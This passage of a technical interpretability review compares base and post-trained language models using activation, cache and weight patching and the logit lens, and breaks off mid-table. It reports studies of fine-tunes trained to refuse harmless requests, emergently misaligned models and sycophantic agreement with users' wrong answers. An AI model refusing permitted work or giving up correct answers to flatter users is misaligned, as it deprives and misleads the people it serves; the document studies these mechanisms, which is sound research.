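| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

From layer 20 on, swapping the states at the statement's tokens transferred none of the effect, while swapping only the last token's state transferred 89%. At layers 12 and 14, the two columns sum to 119%, so these percentages aren't parts of a whole either.

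The peak at layer 12 appeared only in the finer sweep. Laubrock had first patched only at layers 8 and 16. At layer 16, patching the statement's states had a partial effect in the OLMo 2 base model and none in the SFT model, which on its own would suggest that the statement plays a minor role.

In Apertus, the repair appeared mainly in the states after the statement, which transferred 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. The states within the statement never transferred more than 23%. Laubrock added two Gemma 3 models to see which pattern is more common, comparing each base model with its final chat model because no SFT checkpoint is available.

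| Model | Layers | Highest share from the statement alone, into the base model (95% interval) | States after the statement carry nearly everything by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 82% (73–91), layer 12 | layer 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 45% (28–77), layer 12 | layer 20 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 32 | 23% (20–27), layer 14 | layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 19% (15–26), layer 11 | layer 20 |

The contrast is less clear in the Gemma models. In Gemma 3 4B, patching the chat model's states at the statement into the base model barely repaired it, but patching the base model's states into the chat model almost completely undid the repair, lowering d′ from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11. The new representation of the statement was therefore necessary but far from sufficient. In Gemma 3 12B, the positions before the statement carried 90% of the difference at layer 16 and the positions after it only 9%,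 so most of the difference at that depth was in how the model had processed the instruction and the question.

The Gemma results should be interpreted with some caution because both base models gave the permitted answers little probability. For Apertus and Gemma 3 12B, patches into the post-trained model also provide little information because that model's d′ is at the ceiling.

Laubrock also ran OLMo 2 and Apertus with the statement before the question. Nothing before the statement then indicates the task, so the states at the statement cannot depend on it. In OLMo 2, patching these states still transferred 36%, 75% and 61% at layers 10, 12 and 14. SFT had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated sentence, whether or not the task comes first. In Apertus, patching the states at the statement did not repair the base model at any layer, and the states after the statement produced the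 whole repair from layer 12 on. The corresponding test for the authorship judgments would use a prompt without the opening instruction.

### When later positions have already read the text

A null result from swapping the text states at one layer is easy to misread. If the experimenter swaps them after layer 16, the patch only changes what later positions can attend to from layer 17 on. The question and the cue have already attended to the recipient's own text states in the first 16 layers, and the patch doesn't remove any information they picked up there.

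A patch at a low layer has the opposite problem. The later positions will read the donor's states, but those states contain only the first few layers of the donor's processing. Suppose the donor computes at the text positions in layer 10 that a text sounds machine-written, and in both models the question positions read this information in layer 12. Swapping the text states transfers the difference only if the patch is made after layer 10 or 11. A sweep over layers 8, 12 and 16 would miss it, because layer 8 is too early and the other two are too late.

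If the text positions build up the information gradually while later positions read it, a patch at any single layer transfers only some of it, so finding no effect at any layer is not conclusive. The OLMo 2 result for authorship is good evidence, but not proof, that SFT didn't change the relevant part of the text representation.

A large effect from the positions after the text is ambiguous for the same reason. Their states include everything the donor has gathered from its own version of the text. With negated statements in OLMo 2, for example, patching the statement's positions at layer 12 produced most of the repair. From layer 20 on, patching them had no effect, and patching the later positions produced the repair.

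#### Swapping the text at every layer up to a given depth

A patch at many layers at once would avoid the problem. Let $T$ be the text positions. The experimenter runs the recipient on the prompt and, after the embedding step and after every layer $l$ up to $k$, overwrites the rows in $T$ with the donor's:

$$Z_l[T] \leftarrow Z^D_l[T], \qquad l = 0, 1, \ldots, k.$$

The recipient's own weights still process the question and the cue, but in every layer up to $k + 1$ those positions read the donor's activations for the text. With $k = L$, they never read the recipient's own activations for it. If this patch still transfers nothing, the donor's representation of the text can't produce the change by itself. Laubrock identifies this as the experiment that would separate what the later positions read from what they compute, but did not run it.

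In the complementary experiment, the donor processes the question and the cue, while the recipient processes the text. The donor's saved question states can't be used here, because they already contain information from the donor's own text states. The donor's weights must instead recompute the question states while attending to the recipient's text states.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) introduce position grafting, which runs each token through either the fine-tuned or the pretrained weights in all layers. Later tokens attend to the resulting keys and values. They developed the method because an early patch at the last token overwrites information that helps select what to fetch from earlier words, and a late patch removes what the model has already fetched.

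One study fine-tuned four language models on roughly 10,000 short articles and questions about which actors starred together in invented films. It then gave each model a headline with one actor's name and checked whether the co-star was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly the full accuracy of the fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except at these tokens gave an accuracy close to zero. For some models and sentence templates, using them at only one of the two places was enough.

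So the fine-tuned models could store a new fact with the name when they read it, retrieve the fact just before answering, or do both. Fine-tuning had taught these models facts, and a judgment or an attitude may behave differently. But the design carries over directly, and Nief and colleagues say it works for most kinds of post-training. For the authorship prompt, four runs per text would be enough: base weights everywhere, SFT weights everywhere, SFT weights only at the text, and SFT weights only after it. A share of 0.1 for the text and 0.9 for the later positions would mean SFT changed how the model uses the text. Two shares near 0 would mean the change requires SFT weights both at the text and after it. The instruction should get separate runs, since its states transferred up to half of the difference in the lower layers.

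### Exchanging stored keys and values

Attention reads an earlier position $s$ only through two vectors that the layer computes from its state $z_s$, a key and a value:

$$k_s = W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}(z_s), \qquad v_s = W_V\,\mathrm{Norm}(z_s).$$

The keys determine how strongly a later position attends to $s$, and the values are what it receives from $s$. Models store both for every token in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In an ordinary transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through these stored vectors.

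Loos and Eberle copy one model's cache into another, replacing the keys and values in all layers from the start of the prompt up to a chosen token. This prevents the recipient's later tokens from reading its own version of that part. It also transfers slightly more than a residual stream patch, in which the recipient's $W_K$ and $W_V$ process the donor's states. The copied keys and values also reflect any changes in the donor's own $W_K$ and $W_V$.

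The "base" model in this study is a chat model, so "original model" is a clearer name. The other model in each pair is the original model after training on one narrow task with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add a small trainable update to the weights.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks each:

- Four conventions: always answering in German, writing only in lower case, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step despite an instruction to give only the final number.
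- Four dispositions: misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and agreeing with false claims about geography (sycophancy).
- Four capabilities: extracting records in JSON format, parsing sentences into a formal structure, and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and of Hungarian words.

For each task, they swapped three different portions of the cache: the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and all the words generated so far. The first two swaps always give the same one-word answer, because the recipient always computes the current token with its own weights. The donor's keys and values for the last prompt token therefore affect the reply only from its second word.

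Running the swap in both directions tests whether the fine-tuned model's cache is enough to bring out the behaviour in the original model, and whether the fine-tuned model still shows the behaviour when it reads the original model's cache. Loos and Eberle combine the two answers into four groups.

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its own cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache brings out the behaviour in the original model | German, lower case, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
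| Cache doesn't bring it out | Misalignment in Qwen, if the swap leaves out the last prompt token | JSON extraction, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

Conventions and dispositions mostly transferred with the stored states of the prompt, and capabilities mostly did not, but some cases were intermediate. On Qwen2.5, only about 48% of the original model's replies were in lower case after the swap. Pronunciation transferred in part. Sycophancy depended on how much of the cache came from the donor. The original Llama model already reasoned step by step some of the time.

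Loos and Eberle suggest that such fine-tuning acts like steering written into the prompt, which activates an ability the original model already has. They note that a plain request in the prompt produces all four conventions about as well as training does, so it makes sense that altered states at the prompt's tokens can produce them too. By contrast, a short request would not teach a model to transcribe Georgian.

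The grouping also depends on how strongly the training changed the weights. At the standard learning rate, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it read the original model's cache. After training at ten times that rate, it still gave 64% of its replies in German, and this rose to 86% at twenty times the rate. Updating all the weights had a similar effect to LoRA at about eight times the learning rate. In the most extreme run, the fully fine-tuned model almost always answered in German, but the original model gave only 21% of its replies in German when it read the fine-tuned model's cache.

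Chat models' post-training usually updates all the weights and uses far more data than these fine-tunes, so we can't assume that their conventions and dispositions also sit mainly in the cache. Lin and colleagues, cited by Loos and Eberle, came closer to this comparison by running instruction-tuned models on the caches of their base models. Most of the models they tested became more harmful, so at least some safety behaviour in those models relied on how the chat model itself had processed the prompt.

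### Chat-template tokens as carriers of behaviour

Loos and Eberle also extended the swapped part of the cache one token at a time. At each step, they measured whether the recipient's predictions were closer to those of the original model (0) or the fine-tuned one (1). Each step adds the donor's processing of one more token to its processing of all the earlier ones. A jump in this score at a token therefore comes from what the donor does at that token, not from information it had collected there from earlier words by some middle layer.

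The jumps came at a few tokens, most of them in the system prompt or the chat template. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 was the donor, much of the shift for German, lower case, step-by-step reasoning and two of the three kinds of misalignment occurred in the system prompt. The system prompt precedes the user's message, so the stored states of its tokens can't contain anything about that message. The user's message mostly added little, while the template tokens between it and the reply added more, especially for the dispositions.

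In Qwen3.5, which has no default system prompt, almost the entire shift came from the nine template tokens before the reply, which close the user's turn, open the assistant's and contain an empty reasoning block. When the fine-tuned model supplied the cache up to the end of the user's message, the measure for conventions and dispositions was still only 0.02 to 0.17.

All these tokens are identical in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that training can store a behaviour in the few positions that never change. The measure is limited because it scores predictions on text the donor wrote, not how often the recipient would show the behaviour by itself. But the curves mostly agree with the rates from freely generated replies. Loos and Eberle also cite a study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that replacing the cache for the tokens before the user's message with the original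 model's cache was enough to restore alignment in misaligned fine-tunes.

The best evidence on the step from a base model to a chat model comes from Minder and colleagues. Of the features that their improved crosscoder found only in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, 40% were active mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activations on template tokens.

To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues kept the chat model's middle-layer states at the template tokens, put the base model's states everywhere else, and ran the chat model's upper layers on the result. The KL divergence from the intact chat model was 0.507 over the first nine tokens they scored and 0.239 over full replies. This matched or slightly improved on adding the more chat-specific half of the selected features at all positions, which had halved the divergence over the early tokens. So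 a handful of tokens that mark whose turn it is accounted for about half of the early difference, though Minder and colleagues point out that a considerable part remained.

Here too, the template states came from an intact run of the chat model, so by the middle layer they could already have read whatever that model had computed at the user's tokens. The result shows that much of the difference has reached the template tokens by that depth, but not that chat training left the processing of the user's message unchanged.

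Laubrock's prompts contained no template tokens, yet the difference still ended up in the positions after the text. Laubrock concludes that the relevant positions may be wherever the prompt poses the task, whether in template tokens or ordinary words. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the difference has to reach the last position in any prompt. But the difference did not have to get there by the middle of the network, and the instruction did not have to contribute before the model had read the text. If both models read the template, its tokens should be swapped as a separate set. Otherwise, an apparent effect of the question or the answer cue may come from the template markers around it.

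## Testing whether a late-layer change works on the base model's earlier states

A behaviour that post-training produces often shows up only in the late layers of the chat model. Those layers may give the new answer only when they receive states that post-training has also changed. The behaviour's late appearance therefore doesn't show that post-training left the earlier computation alone and only added a step near the output that turns the same internal state into a different answer.

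On the voting-age question, the log-odds of "No" over "Yes" are −0.41 for the base model and +2.20 for the chat model. Suppose that replacing the chat model's late stack (all layers above a chosen boundary) with the base model's lowers the score to +0.10. On the chat model's earlier states, then, the late stack accounts for 2.10 of the 2.61 points between the models. It would be a mistake to assume the same effect on the base model's states, which this experiment didn't test. The chat model's late stack might add just as much there, or almost nothing.

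### Four combinations of lower layers and late stack

Zhou's proposed test fills in the missing case. Let $U_B$ and $U_C$ be the residual streams that the base and chat models' lower layers produce at the boundary, at all positions. Let $L_B$ and $L_C$ be the two late stacks, and $Y(U, L)$ the score when stack $L$ runs on states $U$. Two of the four combinations are the unpatched models, and the other two are hybrids. Here is the example with an invented value for the second hybrid.

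| | Base late stack | Chat late stack | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base states | −0.41 | +0.30 | +0.71 |
| Chat states | +0.10 | +2.20 | +2.10 |

The last column contains the two replacement effects,

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_C) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_C = Y(U_C, L_C) - Y(U_C, L_B),$$

and the interaction is their difference, $I = \Delta_C - \Delta_B$, here 1.39.

A late change is self-contained if $\Delta_B$ is large and $I$ is close to zero, because the new late stack then works equally well on states from a model that never had the training. If $\Delta_C$ is large and $\Delta_B$ is small, the late layers express the behaviour but can't produce it without the chat model's earlier computation. A near-zero $I$ isn't enough to show that a change is self-contained, because $I$ is also zero when the late stack has no effect on either set of states. Zhou therefore recommends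 reporting $\Delta_B$, $\Delta_C$ and $I$ together.

Zhou ran the test on five pairs of base and chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with the boundary at about 60% of the depth. The score was the logit of the chat model's token minus that of the base model's token at their first disagreement. On average, the chat late stack added 0.759 logits on base states and 2.439 on chat states, so

$$I = 2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680.$$

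When the late stack received base states, it kept only about 31% of the effect it had in its own model. The interaction was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.25 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 for Mistral 7B.

The interaction can be positive even if the chat late stack only scales up the preference that reaches it. Suppose it triples that preference. If the base late stack gives −1 on base states and +1 on chat states, the chat late stack gives −3 and +3. The effects are then −2 and +2, and the interaction is 4. Post-trained models tend to give more extreme log-odds, so some scaling is plausible. It can't be the whole explanation here, because the effect on base states, $\Delta_B$, would then be negative, and Zhou's average is positive.

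The most likely token is a useful second measure because scaling all logits equally doesn't change it. Switching to the chat late stack made the chat model's token the most likely one in 22.3% of cases on base states and 51.3% on chat states. On chat states, the switch restores the intact chat model, so that token is always the most likely one afterwards. The base late stack must therefore have already ranked it highest in roughly half of cases on chat states. By this measure, the chat model's lower layers transferred more of the behaviour than its late stack did.

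When run on the base model's earlier states, the chat model's late layers changed the most likely token in 48.6% of cases, but they produced the chat model's token less than half as often. The change was often to some other token.

### The choice of boundary and of tokens

Zhou repeated the test at seven boundaries.

| Boundary (share of depth) | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Last layer only |
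|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average interaction (logits) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 1.69 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

All five pairs had a positive interaction at every boundary, so the positive result doesn't depend on choosing a particular boundary. The shape of the curve is less informative. As in a layer sweep, the architecture fixes both ends, here at or near zero, so the peak between them doesn't show where post-training acted.

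The effect is specific to the points where the models disagree. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at positions before the disagreement, only 3% of the interaction remained. The effect also extends beyond a single token. For four instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Zhou wrote out short continuations from the base and chat models and scored both in all four combinations. The interaction was 2.71 logits over eight further tokens, compared with 1.17 for the first token of the same cases. Shuffled continuations still gave 0.87, so part of the increase doesn't depend on word order.

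Zhou fixed these continuations in advance instead of letting the hybrids generate their own, and presents the interaction as a local measure of next-token compatibility.

### Seven models from the same base

The size of the interaction varies widely even among models with a common origin. Zhou compared seven published descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and the same boundary at layer 19 of 32.

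| Descendant | Interaction (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | +0.46 | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 | +1.27 to +1.51 |
| Meta Instruct | +1.57 | +1.45 to +1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 | +1.56 to +1.74 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | +1.73 | +1.64 to +1.83 |
| Tülu 3 final | +2.20 | +2.09 to +2.32 |

OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, is the clearest case of a late-layer change that works without altered earlier states. On maths prompts, its late stack raised the score by 3.430 logits when run on the base model's earlier states and by 3.275 when run on OpenMath2's own. The interaction, −0.154, is not reliably different from zero. This late effect is larger than the average for the five chat models, so a large late effect doesn't have to depend on altered earlier states.

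Further training doesn't always create an interaction either. Zhou further pretrained the same base model on code or on biomedical text, which improved its predictions of new text from the same field by nearly 5%. On the 1,400 general prompts, the interactions were −0.002 and +0.018. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction rose to +0.283, so the choice of prompts matters. Meta's Instruct model also scored differently across prompt sets, with 1.25 on the 600 prompts of the five-pair comparison and 1.57 on the 1,400 general prompts.

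The table doesn't show why the models differ, because their training data, methods and amounts of training all vary. The scored tokens vary too, because each descendant first diverges from the base model at its own position and on its own pair of tokens.

### The same responses, requested in a different way

To isolate one cause, Zhou trained pairs of models on identical responses. Each response gave the solution to a short problem in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or text spelled backwards. One model in each pair learned to use a format in response to an ordinary instruction, and the other in response to a made-up code in the prompt, such as "DAX". The problems, number of updates and training settings were also the same. Every model used the requested format in at least 99.8% of new cases.

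| Base model | Interaction with ordinary instructions (three runs) | Interaction with codes (three runs) | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.83, +0.37, +1.58 | +3.88, +9.87, +5.71 | +5.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.55, −6.22, −3.82 | −2.45, −2.50, +2.91 | +4.18 |

The codes raised the interaction in all six pairs of runs. Zhou suggests that the base model's states already represent an ordinary request for JSON, so the changed late layers can use them directly. The base model's states at "DAX" identify the code but not the format it stands for, so the fine-tuned lower layers have to add that information. Two models can therefore learn to give the same responses but differ in how much they rely on changes to their lower and upper layers.

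The experiment gives stronger evidence that the two kinds of request differ than it gives for the size of either interaction. With Llama, five of the six interactions are negative, meaning that the fine-tuned late layers helped the target token more when run on the base model's states than on the fine-tuned model's own states, possibly because the fine-tuned lower layers had already raised the target and left the late layers less to add.

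The result for Qwen3-4B also depends on the comparison token. Zhou first compared the target with a different alternative in each version of the prompt, then switched to one alternative for both versions before pooling the runs. Without any comparison token, the difference for Qwen3-4B falls from 5.56 to 2.15 logits (interval 0.06 to 5.05), while Llama's hardly changes, at 4.13. The experiment used three runs per condition and a simple formatting task, so it shows that the kind of request can matter, but not how much it contributes to the differences between published chat models.

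Transfer between checkpoints also works with written text instead of internal states. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 Instruct finish addition problems from one another's written reasoning. Given the same reasoning, all three reached similar accuracy, and reasoning from the final checkpoint helped all of them. The improvement was in the reasoning the final checkpoint wrote, which the earlier checkpoints could use without further training.

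### Reading the interaction off a sweep in both directions

Writing out the two replacement effects and collecting terms gives

$$I = \big[Y(U_B, L_B) + Y(U_C, L_C)\big] - \big[Y(U_B, L_C) + Y(U_C, L_B)\big].$$

The first bracket is the sum of the two unpatched models' scores, and the second is the sum of the two hybrids' scores, so the interaction is zero exactly when these sums are equal. A layer sweep in both directions produces both hybrids at every boundary, so the four-cell test needs no further runs.

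In terms of transfer shares, the formula becomes

$$I = (T_{\text{base}\to\text{chat}} - T_{\text{chat}\to\text{base}})\,\big[Y(U_C, L_C) - Y(U_B, L_B)\big].$$

The interaction is the gap between the two sweep curves multiplied by the difference between the models. The production and removal onsets can therefore differ only if the interaction is nonzero at some boundary. An ordinary sweep differs from Zhou's version only in that each hybrid keeps its recipient's output step, which then counts as part of the late stack.

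Laubrock doesn't report an interaction, but the published hybrids are enough to calculate one. The following is our own arithmetic. For Apertus on the short chats, d′ was −0.23 for the base model and −0.73 for the SFT model. With a boundary after layer 8, it was −0.27 for base layers under SFT layers and −0.31 for SFT layers under base layers. The effects of switching to the SFT model's upper 24 layers are

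$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = -0.27 - (-0.23) = -0.04, \qquad \Delta_{\text{SFT}} = -0.73 - (-0.31) = -0.42,$$

so the interaction is −0.38. The sums agree: −0.96 for the unpatched models minus −0.58 for the hybrids. The sign is negative because SFT lowered d′.

A researcher who tested only base layers on top of the SFT model's states would attribute 84% of the total drop (0.42 of 0.50) to the upper layers, while one who tested only SFT layers on top of base states would attribute 8% to them. The SFT model's upper layers matter a great deal for this judgment, but they are not a filter that works on the base model's states.

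The uncertainty in the −0.38 interaction combines the errors of four d′ values, and estimating it would require resampling the same texts in all four combinations. The −0.38 is also specific to d′. Because d′ depends on how the texts are ordered, effects that add up exactly in log-odds may not add up in d′, so the interaction is worth calculating for both.

### Where a signal takes effect and which weights produce it

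The four-cell test treats the late stack as one block. To find out which attention heads or neurons matter, researchers usually patch the activations of single components, but this can confuse where a signal takes effect with which changed weights produce it.

Take one component, such as an attention head. Let $f^B$ and $f^C$ be the functions it computes with base and chat weights, and $z^B$ and $z^C$ the inputs it receives in the two models. Cross-model activation patching replaces $f^B(z^B)$ with $f^C(z^C)$. This change has two parts:

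$$f^C(z^C) - f^B(z^B) = \big[f^C(z^B) - f^B(z^B)\big] + \big[f^C(z^C) - f^C(z^B)\big].$$

The first part comes from the component's own changed weights and the second from its changed input. If post-training didn't change the component's weights, the first part is zero, but patching the component's activation could still transfer the whole behaviour.

Weight patching, which Sun and colleagues introduced, transfers only the first part. It keeps the base model and the prompt but replaces one component's weights with those of the fine-tuned model. For an MLP neuron, these weights determine when it activates and what it writes to the residual stream. For an attention head, they are the query and output weights, but not the key and value weights, since several heads can share those.

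Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with cross-model activation patching on the same base and instruction-tuned Llama models and the same prompts. The tasks were six instructions that a program can check, such as answering entirely in capital letters. To score a patch, they took the tuned model's states at one layer in the middle or upper part of the network and computed the average difference between those with the instruction and those without it. They then measured how closely the patched model's state pointed in the direction of this difference, as a share of the gap between the base and tuned models.

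On the capital-letters task, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, whereas weight patching mainly identified neurons in the lower layers. Disabling a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons recovered substantially more.

Sun and colleagues conclude that changed neurons in the lower layers create a signal representing the instruction, which attention heads then collect and pass on. To check this, they traced which earlier neurons supply the 20 highest-ranked heads and compared them with the neurons identified by weight patching. Averaged over the tasks, the overlap was 54 to 57% for the best-matching head and 34 to 37% over all 20 heads, depending on the model. This is decent support for a link, though a large part of the two sets differs.

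The preference for neurons over heads may partly reflect the design. Weight patching replaces all of a neuron's weights but only two of the four kinds of weights in a head, so it misses any change in the keys and values. Testing every neuron separately took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one, so Sun and colleagues screened the neurons with an approximation that takes seconds. In the smallest model, 80% of the approximation's top 1,000 neurons were also in the exact top 1,000, but in the largest model only 49% were.

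A more basic limit follows from Zhou's results. A weight patch runs the new weights on the base model's inputs, so it measures the equivalent of $\Delta_B$ for a single component. Weights that work only when earlier layers have also changed will score low, even if the tuned model needs them. Zhou found large interactions in instruction-tuned models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which Sun and colleagues also studied. Some of the middle-layer heads may therefore have changed in important ways that weight patching can't detect. Putting the base weights of one component into the tuned model would test this.

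A high score in weight patching is good evidence that a component's changed weights can help create the signal in the base model, while a high score in activation patching shows that the component's output carries the signal, whatever its source. If a component scores low in weight patching, its new weights may be unimportant or may only work together with others. Sun and colleagues saw such joint effects among the early neurons, where disabling a small set could make performance collapse even though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

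The weights that matter can also be in the last layers. Nief and colleagues taught models invented facts about films, and compared models trained on the relevant facts with models trained only on sentences of the same form. When a model retrieved a fact just before answering, the feedforward weights in the final layers had to come from training on the fact itself, but the attention weights could come from training on the sentence form alone.

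## Comparing the two models with the logit lens

Every point on a sweep curve takes a new hybrid run. The logit lens gives a reading at every layer from one ordinary run of each model, so it is often the first thing researchers try. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It treats the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the last one and passes it straight to the final normalization and output matrix. If $z_k$ is the state at the last position after layer $k$ and $W_U$ is the output matrix, the lens gives the next-word probabilities

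$$P_k = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(z_k)\big).$$

After the last layer, the logit lens must give the model's real output. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, confirmed this for every prompt. The check is worth copying because some software returns the last state with the normalization already applied, and applying it again gives wrong probabilities.

For two answers of one token each, the denominator of the softmax cancels and the answer log-odds become

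$$s_k = u \cdot \frac{z_k}{\mathrm{rms}(z_k)}, \qquad u = \gamma \odot (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}).$$

Here $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ are the rows of $W_U$ for the two answers, $\gamma$ holds the learned weights of the final normalization, and rms is the root mean square of the state's coordinates. This form applies to Llama, OLMo and other models with RMS normalization. The lens therefore measures how far the state points along a single direction, $u$, in a space of several thousand dimensions.

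The logit lens is similar to stitching. Applying the base model's output step to the chat model's state after layer 12 is equivalent to running a hybrid of 12 chat layers followed directly by the base output step. The corresponding hybrid in a sweep also runs base layers 13 to 32 before the output step. If the two methods give different results, the difference comes from those 20 layers, which can transform the state and bring in information from other positions.

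### From two curves to a separation depth

The comparison takes five steps.

1. Run both models on the same tokens and save the state at the last position after every layer, starting with the embeddings.
2. Convert each state into answer log-odds, and average over both orders of the options.
3. At every layer, subtract the base model's log-odds from the chat model's.
4. Divide this gap by the gap after the last layer. The separation depth is the earliest layer at which the ratio reaches a threshold, fixed in advance, and stays above it.
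5. Resample the items to get an interval, as for an onset layer.

Here are invented readings for the voting-age question.

| After layer | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.35 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Chat model | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.50 | −2.60 | −2.20 |
| Gap | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.70 | −1.85 | −2.90 | −2.61 |
| Share of final gap | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

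With a threshold of 0.5, the curves separate somewhere in layers 21 to 24. In practice there is no reason to skip layers, since the readings take almost no compute.

Log-odds from the lower half of the network need careful interpretation, because the lens usually gives both answers a negligible probability there. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers but forbade the natural one, for example by asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". In the first 22 of the model's 28 layers, the lens gave the forbidden word a probability near zero with or without the prohibition. The 30% rule for permitted answers would exclude nearly all of these layers.

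### Each model's own output matrix, or a shared one

Post-training changes $W_U$ and $\gamma$ as well as the layers, so the direction $u$ differs between the two models. Write $\hat z$ for a state divided by its rms, and the superscripts $B$ and $C$ for base and chat. If each model uses its own output step, the gap is

$$s^C_k - s^B_k = u^B \cdot (\hat z^C_k - \hat z^B_k) + (u^C - u^B)\cdot \hat z^C_k.$$

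The first term is the difference between the states when both are decoded with the base model's output step. The second term is the difference between two decodings of the same state.

The second term can be large even when the states are identical. For example, if both models have the two-coordinate state $\hat z = (1, 1)$, with $u^B = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $u^C = (0.5, -1.5)$, the base model's lens gives 0 and the chat model's gives −1. A plot would show the chat model leaning towards "No" at this layer, even though its layers up to this point have produced the same state as the base model's.

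One symptom that is easy to look for is a gap between the curves before the first layer. The state at the last position is then just the embedding of the colon in "Answer:", which is the same for every question, so the gap can't have anything to do with voting. But a small gap there doesn't rule out a larger one in later layers, where the states point in other directions.

Using the same output step for both models removes the second term, but one of the two curves then no longer ends at its model's real answer. It is best to plot three versions: each model with its own output step, both with the base model's, and both with the chat model's. If the separation depth is about the same in all three, the choice of output step doesn't matter. Its effect varies between model pairs. Exchanging the output step barely changed Zhou's main result, but in Apertus, a hybrid with all 32 layers from the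 base model still didn't match the base model because the output step had been exchanged.

Leaving out the normalization also makes the curves seem to separate later than they do. Hidden states tend to grow in norm as layers add to them, so unnormalized log-odds are too small in the lower layers.

### An opinion that patching detects before the lens

The lens can only show content that already has the form of output words. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can leave out. It applies the lens and patching to the same prompts to study sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. The study works within one chat model at a time, so it patches between two prompts rather than two checkpoints.

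Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered multiple-choice science questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". For about a third of the questions that the model could demonstrably answer correctly, at least one such opinion changed its answer. Chen and colleagues kept only these questions.

They applied the lens at the last token and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. All four stayed near the chance level of 0.25 through layer 16 (counting from 0). From layer 17 on, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply when the prompt left out the user's opinion, and the probability of the user's letter rose sharply when the prompt included it. On this evidence alone, the opinion takes effect at layer 17.

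Then they patched the last token's state from the prompt without the opinion into the prompt with it, one layer at a time, and measured how much this restored the original answer. The recovery began at around layer 12. As a control, they made a third prompt with no opinion but with two of the letters swapped, so that the right answer changed, for example from D to B. Patching into this prompt had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from then on, which matches the lens. Something related to the opinion had therefore reached the last token about five layers before any answer did, so patching isn't just a more sensitive way to detect what the lens detects.

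Most of this signal came from a few attention heads in the lower layers. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. To find out what these heads transmit, Chen and colleagues copied single head outputs between unrelated trivia questions. The heads above layer 16 made the other question's wrong answer much more likely, so they carry the answer itself. The early heads had only about a fifth of that effect. They seem to carry a pointer, such as "the option the user named", which would do little to promote the other question's answer in a prompt where the user named something else. No output word corresponds to such a pointer, so there is no reason to expect it to lie along $u$.

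The results were similar for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The lens first showed the answer at layers 18 and 28, respectively, and the opinion again appeared at an earlier layer.

#### The same heads in the base model

Chen and colleagues also repeated the head patching on the base version of Llama. Nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both versions, with nearly identical average effects (0.117 and 0.118). Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same too, but post-training had made them stronger. The chat model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model.

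"More than doubled" probably overstates the increase, because selecting heads that are strong in the chat model favours those whose effect happens to be overestimated there. A regression of chat effects on base effects across all early heads gives a fairer estimate, with a slope of 1.33. Some of the increase may also come from the prompt format, since the chat model kept its template while the base model was given plain text.

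Post-training changed the early heads but hardly changed the late ones. A logit lens comparison of these two checkpoints would most likely show no difference until about layer 17, where the answers appear, so a researcher with no other evidence would wrongly conclude that post-training had changed the late layers.

### Information that a probe finds before it affects the answer

Patching can also follow another measurement. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether models can identify who is to leave in "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer for "told" but the wrong one for "promised". The test used 48 such items in English, Chinese and German. It measured how often each model answered correctly, how often the lens favoured the right noun at the best layer, and how well a linear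 probe could recover the right noun from the model's states.

| Model | Answers | Lens, best layer | Probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
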